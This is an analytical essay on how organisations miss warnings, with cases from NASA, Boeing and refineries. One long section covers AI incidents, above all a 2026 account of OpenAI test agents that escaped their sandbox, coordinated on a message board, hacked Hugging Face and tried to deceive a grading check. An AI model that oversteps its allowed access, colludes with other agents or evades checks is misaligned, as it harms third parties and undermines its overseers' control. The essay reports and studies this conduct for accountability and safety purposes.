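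OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But its next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause. That model mentioned goblins even more often, although it never had the Nerdy personality, and the company had to add an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but a more dangerous habit could spread between models in the same way, and withdrawing the original feature would not remove it.

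### Slow to notice, quick to reverse

The table compares how long each problem lasted and who noticed it.

| Case | Where the error was | Time until the company corrected it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training | 5 days | Some expert testers, then users |
| Grok, May 2025 | Instructions | Under 2 days | Users |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions, perhaps also training | 16 hours | Users and staff |
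| Claude, August and September 2025 | Serving | 8 days to 6 weeks | Users |
| Goblins in ChatGPT, from November 2025 | Training | More than 5 months | Users and staff |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Default setting, serving and instructions | 34, 15 and 4 days | Users |

The companies usually acted quickly once they knew what to reverse. Most of the delay came from noticing the problem and finding its cause. Obvious faults, such as a chatbot praising Hitler, were noticed within hours, while a slight decline in quality could last for weeks.

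The structural explanation fits how these faults arose. None of the three companies could reliably predict how a new reward or a few lines of text would change a model's behaviour. OpenAI and its competitors also had a commercial reason to please users, who often preferred the flattering answers. Replacing the managers would not have removed either problem.

The institutional explanation works better for why the faults reached the public or stayed there. OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts, and xAI kept Grok running for hours after its staff had seen the replies. Both companies had enough information to decide differently. The explanation is weaker for Anthropic's serving faults, because its staff had little evidence except complaints that closely resembled the usual ones.

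Even a quick reversal does not undo what has already happened to users. In April 2026 Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers, which gave them back some of the service they had lost. OpenAI could restore an older model but not find and correct every piece of bad advice that people had already taken.

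## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: who knew what, and when

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a computer. It can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot does most of its harm through the people who read its answers. An agent may also finish its task before anyone has looked at its work. When OpenAI's chatbots misbehaved, the response was delayed mostly because the problem took time to notice. In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's staff noticed a problem with its agents early, but almost eight weeks passed before anyone stopped the agents.

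In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They copied private source code and some other data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing without its normal protections.

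### Fifty-four days of signs

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the fullest account of what the company's staff knew. According to the report, the trouble began in training on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared software service asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, but others found the note and left their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet without permission.

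The table shows what OpenAI's staff saw after that, counting from 26 May.

| Date | Day | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 0 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | 32 | An alert led on-call staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the service as a message board | They advised that the test need not stop |
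| 5–6 July | 40 | The service had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They treated this as a security incident, closed the known gaps and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | 42 | No new sign | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 16–17 July | 51 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | 54 | An alert pointed to unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | Staff began stopping the tests |

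OpenAI did not notice the break-in, which took place between 11 and 13 July. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. On 19 July the agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered an alert, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

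The entries for 27 June and 5 July are hard to reconcile. By 27 June, the on-call staff had worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. Eight days later, according to the technical report, the board's existence was "not apparent to leaders" in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. The team that saw the board in May had not made them aware of it either. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA, although OpenAI has not explained why the information did not reach these leaders.

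The leaders therefore repaired the problem they could see, a crashed service with a security hole. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board. By 8 July, a day after testing resumed, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board.

The advice of 27 June probably looked more reasonable at the time than it does now, because the agents were taking a hacking test and an alert about hacking could look like a sign that the test was working. The late-May observation is harder to explain this way, because it came from outside that test and involved internet access the agents were not allowed to have.

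OpenAI judged itself differently in two documents that it published on the same day. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, says they "should have", which, unlike "could have", is an admission that the company fell short.

### A test with 198 unsolved tasks

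In the hacking test, called ExploitGym, a model gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI switched off the usual protections so that it could measure the most its models could do and decide what protections they would need before release.

No OpenAI model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Comparing the two groups gives

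(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

Many of these tasks may have had no solution. Wijk and colleagues report the test creators' estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well over 198, so either the estimate is too high or models had sometimes reached the right answer by a route the test did not intend.

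OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and let some agents reason for much longer than its products allow. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. The agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, whereas a person would eventually move on or complain. OpenAI is now expanding its use of scoring that rewards a model for recognising a broken task and stopping.

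The break-in could not have improved the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the new board, they had found a shortcut to the answers. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained each answer. Much of their work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn about this check and pass it by deception, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

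### The employees' warnings

Months before the incident, two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. The report says the executives ignored them. It also says executives told the employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to be released on time.

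The *Times* viewed emails containing the warnings, but the basis for the account of the executives' replies is less clear. According to The Straits Times's summary, OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

OpenAI's account supports what the warnings said. Before the incident, it had systems that checked a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misconduct. These systems covered many training runs and most of the coding agents used by OpenAI's staff, but OpenAI acknowledges that they did not run on the tests that led to the break-in. If the *Times* is right, executives had heard about this kind of gap in time to close it.

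### Misaligned models

A model is misaligned when it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let the three spend six days at its offices, where they examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined. Some coordinated others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group.

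In their written reasoning, the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent called its actions "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped because it had not been asked to attack Hugging Face, then resumed when a different agent posted the word "GO" on the board. A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". The agents had similar instructions, so the instructions alone cannot explain why most of them joined.

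The timeline supports this reading in one important respect, because the behaviour began in training, two months before the break-in. Agents had learned to search their environment for another way to finish a task when a tool was missing or broken, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply during the run.

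This makes the missed sign in late May more serious. The research model was in training during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were open. Leaving them open exposed OpenAI's network and also gave the model more practice at using them, so the company's inaction may have contributed to the misalignment.

However, misalignment explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why nobody stopped them. Wijk and colleagues did not address the second question, because OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside the agreed scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their own report gives the start date as 26 June, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Either way, they did not investigate what OpenAI's staff had seen in May.

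The researchers also disclosed two other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked. And because the records were so long, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had.

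Cotra went further in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get. She and her colleagues have good evidence that these models took harmful actions no person had asked for, whether or not she is right about future models.

### Neglected security

Some critics think this evidence distracts from a simpler failure. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards", the social scientist Hannes Cools said in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). In Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026), the computer scientist Daniel Alabi faults OpenAI for relying on a single assessment at the start of the test, although an agent can gain new abilities as it works. On this view, a company that trains a model to hack and then lets it run for days should expect it to look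 for ways out of its sandbox.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the protections that make a model refuse to hack, since it could not measure the hacking ability of a model that refused. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because OpenAI could have read the agents' reasoning while they worked without changing their scores.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible but may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, staff correctly traced an alert to agents using a message board, but the test continued.

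The response of 5 and 6 July also shows the limits of treating the problem purely as a matter of security. OpenAI's responders took the damaged service offline, withdrew the agents' access, blocked the route the agents had found and warned the supplier, as a competent security team normally would after an intrusion. These steps would probably have been enough against an intruder who had used one flaw and left. But the responders did not change the models, the impossible tasks or the agents' reasons to communicate, and the agents found another way out within about a day of resuming work.

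OpenAI repeated the mistake after the break-in. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

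Security could still have limited the damage. The agents' software supply, their message board and their route to the internet all depended on one shared service, so a failure there defeated several restrictions at once. This was a common-cause failure, like that of the two feedwater lines at Three Mile Island. OpenAI now plans several independent barriers, so that an agent that gets through one will face the others.

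### Management's decisions

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the language of misalignment. They argue that an agent's actions result from people's decisions, and that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. They describe the incident as a 64-day series of ordinary operational failures, for which the law can hold a company responsible. They count the days up to 29 July, when OpenAI found and shut down the last running copy of a model from the research model's family.

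The timeline strongly supports their case. Before the break-in, OpenAI had three chances to look further: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The decision to resume testing on 7 July best meets the counterfactual test. OpenAI had already paused the tests, so it could have kept them paused, and some of its staff already knew about the message board and the unauthorised internet access. If the leaders had waited until someone could explain what the agents had been doing, the attack of 11 July would almost certainly not have happened as it did.

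Stopping the test on 27 June would have been less certain to help, because the agents behind the break-in belonged to later runs and used a new message board. A pause without an investigation might only have delayed the attack, just as postponing *Challenger*'s launch would not have repaired the joint.

However, Nguyen and colleagues overstate what the staff had seen by that date. Their entry for 27 June includes the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, but Wijk and colleagues counted these on the new board, which did not exist until 8 July. The on-call staff were deciding about a strange event inside a test, and the board they saw was an earlier one whose size nobody has published.

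Their account also treats OpenAI as if it were one person who knew everything that any employee knew. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a company should pay for the damage, but it does not explain how the damage happened. The people who advised against stopping the test may never have heard about the observation in May. If so, replacing them with more careful people would not have solved the problem. OpenAI needed a rule that sent every such report to someone with the authority to stop a test.

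Evidence about management does not rule out misalignment. Nguyen and colleagues write that nothing suggests "these agents could not be controlled". They are probably right that OpenAI could have stopped the agents, since it did so in July. But OpenAI ran both the agents that refused and the agents that joined in, so its decisions cannot explain every difference in their behaviour.

### A normal accident?

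OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is close to Perrow's definition of a normal accident. The company names three causes: impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. None would have been very dangerous alone, because a less persistent model would have abandoned an impossible task and an isolated model would have had no other agents to recruit.

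By July the system also had both of Perrow's properties. It was complex, because a service that OpenAI had installed to supply software also let agents communicate, which its designers had not planned. It was tightly coupled once the attack began. The agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's network to controlling several others in under 13 hours, much of it on a Saturday night, so a manager who read a report every morning would have been too late to stop them.

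The weeks before the attack fit Perrow's theory much less well. In May a missing file and a persistent agent had already led to a message board, and agents had reached the internet, so the combination was no longer new by July. OpenAI also had 46 days between the first observation and the attack, far more slack than Knight Capital's 45 minutes.

Perrow would probably answer that a company running thousands of agents sees many odd events and can tell only in hindsight which ones mattered. This is plausible, especially since OpenAI regards cheating by models as common and says it catches most of it. Staff who see cheating every week may stop finding it alarming, which is how normalisation of deviance begins. But different people saw the signs in May, June and July, and unlike NASA's engineers, no single group seems to have watched the danger grow and accepted it at each stage.

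OpenAI could also have required a halt whenever agents crossed a boundary, until someone had explained how and why. This simple rule would have worked without anyone predicting the combination, and it would have applied in May and again in June. It resembles the automatic limit that would have saved Knight most of its money, except that OpenAI would have had days to apply it.

### Between the model and the company

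The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of an AI model, because the harm a model does depends heavily on where and how people use it. Nguyen and colleagues link to this argument to support their own, but it also allows a middle position. One can accept that the research model had dangerous tendencies and still expect most of the protection to come from the system around it.

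OpenAI's experiments after the incident support this position. The company measured how often a model tried to break into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. When the same trained model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in OpenAI's public products, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100.

These results are preliminary and come from the company whose conduct is in question. A hundredfold reduction might also be too small for a test on this scale. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would have remained. With fewer helpers, they might have achieved much less, but in the actual attack one agent found the first working Hugging Face keys and one found the first way to run its own code there.

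The middle position fits the timeline better than any of the others alone. The models' behaviour explains why closing one route on 6 July was not enough, and the missing monitoring explains why OpenAI did not see the agents find another. The middle position is less helpful for deciding who should have acted, because the dates of 27 June and 7 July matter more to that question than any experiment on the model.

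### Was it one company's culture?

The limited evidence suggests that other companies' agents do not behave much better than OpenAI's, which counts against OpenAI's culture being the main cause. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of other companies' agents setting up their own message boards.

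OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left controlled environments and attacked outside systems. The summary is AI-generated and does not separate the three companies' incidents, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic or Meta.

A count of incidents cannot show which company is safest, because a company that runs more tests has more chances to go wrong and one that looks harder finds more to disclose. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen further incidents involving OpenAI that outside researchers or affected companies have since made public.

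The recurrence does suggest that the agents' behaviour has a cause the companies share. They train models in similar ways, reward them for finishing hard tasks, and compete to release them. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, says that a model will pursue its goal by any available means unless its developer trains it otherwise, and that competition gives companies little incentive to add safety controls on their own. This structural explanation would still apply if OpenAI changed its managers.

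Competition might lead a company to skip some monitoring, but it does not explain OpenAI's slow response. Even under competitive pressure, the staff who saw the message board in May could have told the people who handled the crash in July. To find out whether that failure was peculiar to OpenAI, we would need a similar timeline from Anthropic or Meta showing when their employees first saw something wrong.

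### New rules and three dismissals

On 19 July OpenAI's staff stopped the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. During those hours, agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI has since paused some of its training and clarified its rules for such cases, which now specify when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

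Under this rule, the people who want a test to continue have to show that the alert was mistaken. In June the burden of proof was the reverse, and a test continued unless someone could show that it had to stop, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that *Challenger* was not ready. Whether the rule works will depend on what happens to an employee who halts an expensive test because of a false alarm.

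The rule covers alerts from machines, but the warnings the *Times* reported came from people. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, and say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.

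OpenAI denies this. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they have described. It has not said publicly what the breach was, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from reporting problems. The US Navy reduced that risk on its carriers by not punishing sailors for false alarms.

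By November 2026 a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as still under way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. This is the largest gap in the record, and the investigators could fill it. The Rogers Commission had testimony from the people on the call before *Challenger*'s launch, but nobody has yet published similar testimony from the staff who let the test continue on 27 June or from whoever approved its return on 7 July.

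## What the cases share, where they differ, and how common such failures are

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and people in most of the other cases also had some warning. The table compares the main cases on the four questions from the opening section, and includes one success, the aircraft carriers.

| Case | What did the organisation intend? | What happened? | Who knew what, and when? | Which decision would have changed the result? |
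|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile test at Vandenberg, 1962 | To deter a Soviet attack | The base launched a test missile during the Cuban crisis | The Air Force had the schedule, but Washington did not know of the launch | Cancelling tests when the alert began |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | To generate power safely | About half the core melted | An engineer at the manufacturer had warned colleagues 13 months earlier | Sending his warning to the plants |
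| Aircraft carriers, 1980s | To train crews and land aircraft safely | The *Enterprise* had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong engine setting | Any sailor who saw a danger could stop flying | A rule against stopping without permission might have made it worse |
| *Challenger*, 1986 | To launch on schedule and return the crew | A joint leaked and seven people died | Engineers had known of the damage since 1981, and objected the night before | Waiting for warmer weather, or grounding the shuttle until it had a new seal |
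| *Columbia*, 2003 | To complete the mission and return the crew | Foam damaged a wing and seven people died | Engineers saw the strike on film the next day | Photographing the wing, then attempting a rescue |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | To compete with Airbus without simulator training | Two crashes killed 346 people | Boeing knew of a pilot's slow response in 2012, and an engineer asked about the single sensor in 2015 | Comparing both sensors |
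| Knight Capital, 2012 | To fill customers' orders | The firm lost over $460 million in 45 minutes | Staff received 97 emails about the error before trading began | Checking the servers, or setting an automatic limit |
| HealthCare.gov, 2013 | To open a working site on 1 October | Six people chose a plan on the first day | The agency had 18 written warnings in two years | Appointing one leader early |
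| Starliner, 2024 | To fly two astronauts for 8 to 14 days | The capsule returned empty and the crew waited nine months | NASA knew of faults on earlier flights | Postponing the crewed flight |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | To make ChatGPT more helpful | It flattered people and endorsed bad ideas | Some testers had doubts before the release | Delaying the release to measure flattery |
| Grok, July 2025 | To give engaging, provocative answers | It praised Hitler | Staff saw the replies the next morning | Switching it off at once |
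| Claude, 2025 | To serve the same model reliably | Answers got worse for up to six weeks | Users complained, but staff could not tell this from the usual complaints | None is clear, though better tests might have helped |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | To measure hacking ability in isolation | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face | Staff saw agents using a message board in May and June | Keeping the tests paused on 7 July |

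### Warnings, time and reversibility

In nine of the 12 failures, someone at the organisation or a supplier had some warning before the harm. The exceptions are the missile test, Grok and Claude. The warnings varied widely in quality. Bert Dunn's memo at Babcock & Wilcox proposed a specific rule, while OpenAI's testers could say only that the new model felt off.

Many of the warnings never reached anyone who could act on them. Dunn's warning stalled between two departments, and Boeing did not pass its test result to the regulator. At HealthCare.gov, the most critical reports went only to technical staff. Knight's emails arrived, but nobody read them. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, spoke directly to the managers who were deciding whether to launch *Challenger*, and those managers wanted proof of danger. A better reporting system would have helped Dunn but done little for Thiokol's engineers.

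In most of these cases, time was short only at the end. *Challenger* broke up and the Ethiopian flight crashed within minutes of take-off, and the attack on Hugging Face spread within hours, but the first warnings had come more than eight years, six years and six weeks earlier, respectively. Perrow's idea of tight coupling therefore describes the machines better than the organisations that ran them.

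The failures also differed in whether anyone could undo them. The government repaired HealthCare.gov and OpenAI restored an older model, so both could learn from the failure itself, but NASA and Boeing could not reverse the deaths in their accidents. These cases give little sign that people take more care when a failure would be permanent. NASA had listed a leaking joint as a fault that could destroy the shuttle, but it continued the flights.

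### Choosing cases by their outcome

Most of these cases became well known because something went wrong, which limits what we can learn from them. Barkett and colleagues chose Three Mile Island, *Challenger* and the 737 MAX partly because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and organisations that have not failed rarely release such records. They accept that their cases show how organisations drift towards failure, but not how often that drift ends in failure.

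To learn whether ignoring a warning makes disaster more likely, we would also need to know how often people ignore warnings and nothing happens. NASA's 1983 waiver for the space shuttle's booster joint, for example, looks less damning given how many other waivers there were. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, on a list of over 4,000 critical components. If each waiver covered a different component, roughly three-quarters of the list had one. Nobody could have identified the component that would fail just by checking which ones had waivers.

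Statisticians call this mistake "sampling on the dependent variable", or choosing cases by the result one wants to explain. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) gives the example of someone who studies successful entrepreneurs and finds that nearly all are very optimistic. Optimism may still not help, because the entrepreneurs who failed may have been just as optimistic.

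The research on aircraft carriers has the opposite bias, because the researchers chose organisations that had succeeded. Karlene Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation still in business would qualify, because a dangerous activity could go wrong at any second of the day. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period. They also say that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities, but they give no figures.

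The same problem affects a review that Barkett and colleagues cite as evidence for the structural explanation. The review covered 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, and found signs of normalisation of deviance in every industry, which suggests that the process is common. But if it also occurs in organisations that never have a disaster, it cannot by itself explain why others have one.

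### What a warning looked like beforehand

Selection also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose an organisation receives 100,000 warnings and one in 1,000 is genuine, meaning that a serious failure will follow unless someone acts. When its staff screen the warnings, they catch 90 per cent of the genuine ones and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
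|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not genuine | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,080 | 89,920 | 100,000 |

The share of flagged warnings that are genuine is

90 / 10,080 ≈ 0.009, or about 0.9 per cent.

The screen is fairly accurate, but only one flagged warning in 112 is genuine, because false warnings far outnumber genuine ones. Before a disaster, managers see the genuine warning among 111 others that look much the same. Afterwards, investigators go straight to the warning that mattered, and because staff had flagged it, the managers' decision to ignore it looks inexcusable. Forgetting the other 111 is part of hindsight bias.

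However, a warning that is unlikely to be right may still be worth acting on if the response costs little enough. If acting on a correct warning were certain to prevent a loss like Knight's $460 million, it would have been worth spending up to about $4.1 million on every flagged warning, including the false alarms. Checking eight servers costs far less than that, but grounding a fleet of aircraft may cost far more.

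A second check also helps. If a different team screened the flagged warnings with the same accuracy, and its mistakes were independent of the first team's, 81 genuine warnings and 999 false ones would remain, so about one in 13 would be genuine. Dunn's memo had already passed something like a second check, because it followed a real event at another plant. Screening would also have made the volume of reports less overwhelming. At the rates above, it would flag about 200 of the roughly 2,000 reports that American utilities sent the nuclear regulator each year, or four a week.

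### How often large projects miss their targets

Disasters are too rare to count easily, but projects often miss their budgets or deadlines, and researchers also have records of projects that succeeded. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has built a database of more than 16,000 of them, from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. The database covers 136 countries and goes back to 1910.

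Dan Gardner, Flyvbjerg's co-author, says that slightly under half of the projects in the database met their budget, 8.5 per cent met both budget and schedule, and only 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits (Mind Tools, *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner*, 2023). *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (Project Management Institute, 2026) gives almost the same figures for a later version of the database, which has more than 22,000 projects.

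The 0.5 per cent figure does not mean that organisations lose control of the other 99.5 per cent. A project that opens a day late fails the test, just like one that opens ten years late. The test also measures success against the original promises, which may have been the wrong ones. The Sydney Opera House opened very late and far over budget but became one of the world's best-known buildings. A German supermarket company introduced an accounting system on time and won awards for it, but abandoned it 15 months later because it did not suit the business, after spending half a billion euros on it.

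The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate counts as the original. Suppose a government expects a railway to cost £100 million, signs a contract for £130 million after adding two stations, and pays £143 million. The overrun is 43 per cent against the early estimate and 10 per cent against the contract price. The 43 per cent partly reflects a decision to build more, which need not involve any loss of control. The construction researcher Peter Love is among those who have disputed Flyvbjerg's account of why projects overrun.

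Flyvbjerg offers two main explanations. The first is optimism. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, and he thinks they misjudge costs and benefits in the same way. The second is strategic misstatement, in which planners deliberately understate costs and exaggerate benefits to win approval. Because projects compete for limited money, an honest planner may lose to one who promises larger benefits at a lower cost. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein suspect that many planners fall between the two, because they sincerely come to believe the figures that suit them.

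Officials can also hide an overrun by measuring costs against a later, higher budget instead of the original. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, says the organisers of the London Olympics made a large overrun look like a small saving this way. Changing the target whenever a project misses it directly weakens control, because it leaves the controller no error to correct.

Alexander Budzier, an Oxford researcher who works with the larger database, reports that most projects spend 3 to 5 per cent of their cost on planning, while those that meet all three targets spend 20 to 30 per cent. This would be good evidence for the institutional explanation if the extra planning caused the better results. But only about 110 projects (0.5 per cent of 22,000) met all three targets, and they may have had easier tasks or more patient sponsors. Budzier also runs a firm that advises governments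 on large projects, so he has a commercial interest in the view that better preparation would help.

### Can underestimating difficulty help?

The economist Albert Hirschman thought a poor forecast could be a good thing. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), based on 11 projects, he argued that planners underestimate the difficulties but also underestimate their ability to solve them. Suppose planners expect a dam to cost 100 and bring benefits of 120. If they knew it would cost 150, they would cancel it. Because they don't know, they start building, and by the time the trouble appears it is too late to withdraw. They then find new uses for the water, which raise the benefits to 180. The project ends with a gain of 30 instead of the 20 they expected. Hirschman called the ignorance that made this possible the "Hiding Hand".

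Hirschman described two ways in which planners hide a project's difficulties from themselves. They may present it as a simple copy of something that worked elsewhere, although local conditions differ, or as a complete programme for which experts have already found all the answers. He regarded both as crutches that planners would discard as they gained experience and confidence.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested the idea on 2,062 projects in 104 countries, completed between 1927 and 2013. If Hirschman was right about typical projects, benefits should usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. Complete records over a project's life are rare, so they compared construction costs and first-year benefits with the forecasts. This could be unfair to Hirschman, because creative solutions may take years to produce benefits. They answer that, where longer records exist, projects with disappointing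 benefits in the first year tend to have disappointing benefits later too.

The pattern Hirschman described appeared in about a fifth of the projects. Philipp Lepenies, Graham Room and Lavagnon Ika criticised the test, and Flyvbjerg summarises their objections in his reply. Room argued that the test left out a project's wider effects on development. Flyvbjerg cites a review of transport projects that found such effects, where they existed, typically added 10 to 20 per cent to the benefits. That would be enough for a project that had narrowly missed its target, but not for one with half the benefits it needed.

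Ika offered rival data from World Bank supervisors, whom he asked to recall a project they knew and rate its performance on a seven-point scale. He found that only 3 per cent of the 161 projects combined higher costs with lower benefits, and that Hirschman's pattern was about four times as common. Flyvbjerg objects that people remember their projects as better than they were. Ika also split the scale unevenly, counting scores of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so supervisors who answered at random would have reported success 57 per cent of the time.

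Flyvbjerg's records are better evidence about costs than the supervisors' memories. But the two studies may differ partly in how they sort projects. Flyvbjerg puts every project into one of two groups, while Ika's figures imply that about 85 per cent of his projects belonged to neither. Even on Flyvbjerg's figures, one project in five did better than its planners could reasonably have expected. Planners still cannot rely on their projects being in that fifth, and Hirschman's favourite example, a paper mill in Pakistan, later failed badly.

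### A test on oil refineries

The overrun figures provide little evidence about Perrow's theory, which concerns accidents. Frederick Wolf tested that theory in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes his method. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes that link them, and the points where pipes meet and staff monitor flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index of the maximum number of states the refinery could be in.

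The number of possible states can become very large. If flow, pressure and temperature at one point can each be low, normal or high, that point has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. Two such points together have 27 × 27 = 729, and three have nearly 20,000.

Wolf rated individual refineries by their engineering, which avoids one of the main problems with Perrow's own chart. The more complex and tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous substances, and more fires and explosions. This supports Perrow's theory, but it does not show that unexpected interactions caused the extra accidents, because a refinery with more pipes also has more places to leak. One corroded pipe can cause a release without any unexpected interaction, and Perrow would not call that a normal accident.

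Sammarco tested a different part of the theory in an experiment. He asked 32 people to operate a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting system, with half starting on each. The participants found the complex version less predictable, harder to follow and harder to use. Perrow had said much the same about the operators at Three Mile Island, but difficulty with a simulated lighting system is only limited evidence about accidents.

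In a later paper, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), Wolf studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant link between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases. He suggested that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself. A plant that cannot afford spare equipment or extra staff has less slack when something fails.

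However, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which also covers 70 refineries in those years, found no significant link between releases and capital spending on health, safety and the environment. Such spending may do little to reduce releases, or plants with more accidents may spend more in response, which would hide any benefit.

### The fall in airline accidents

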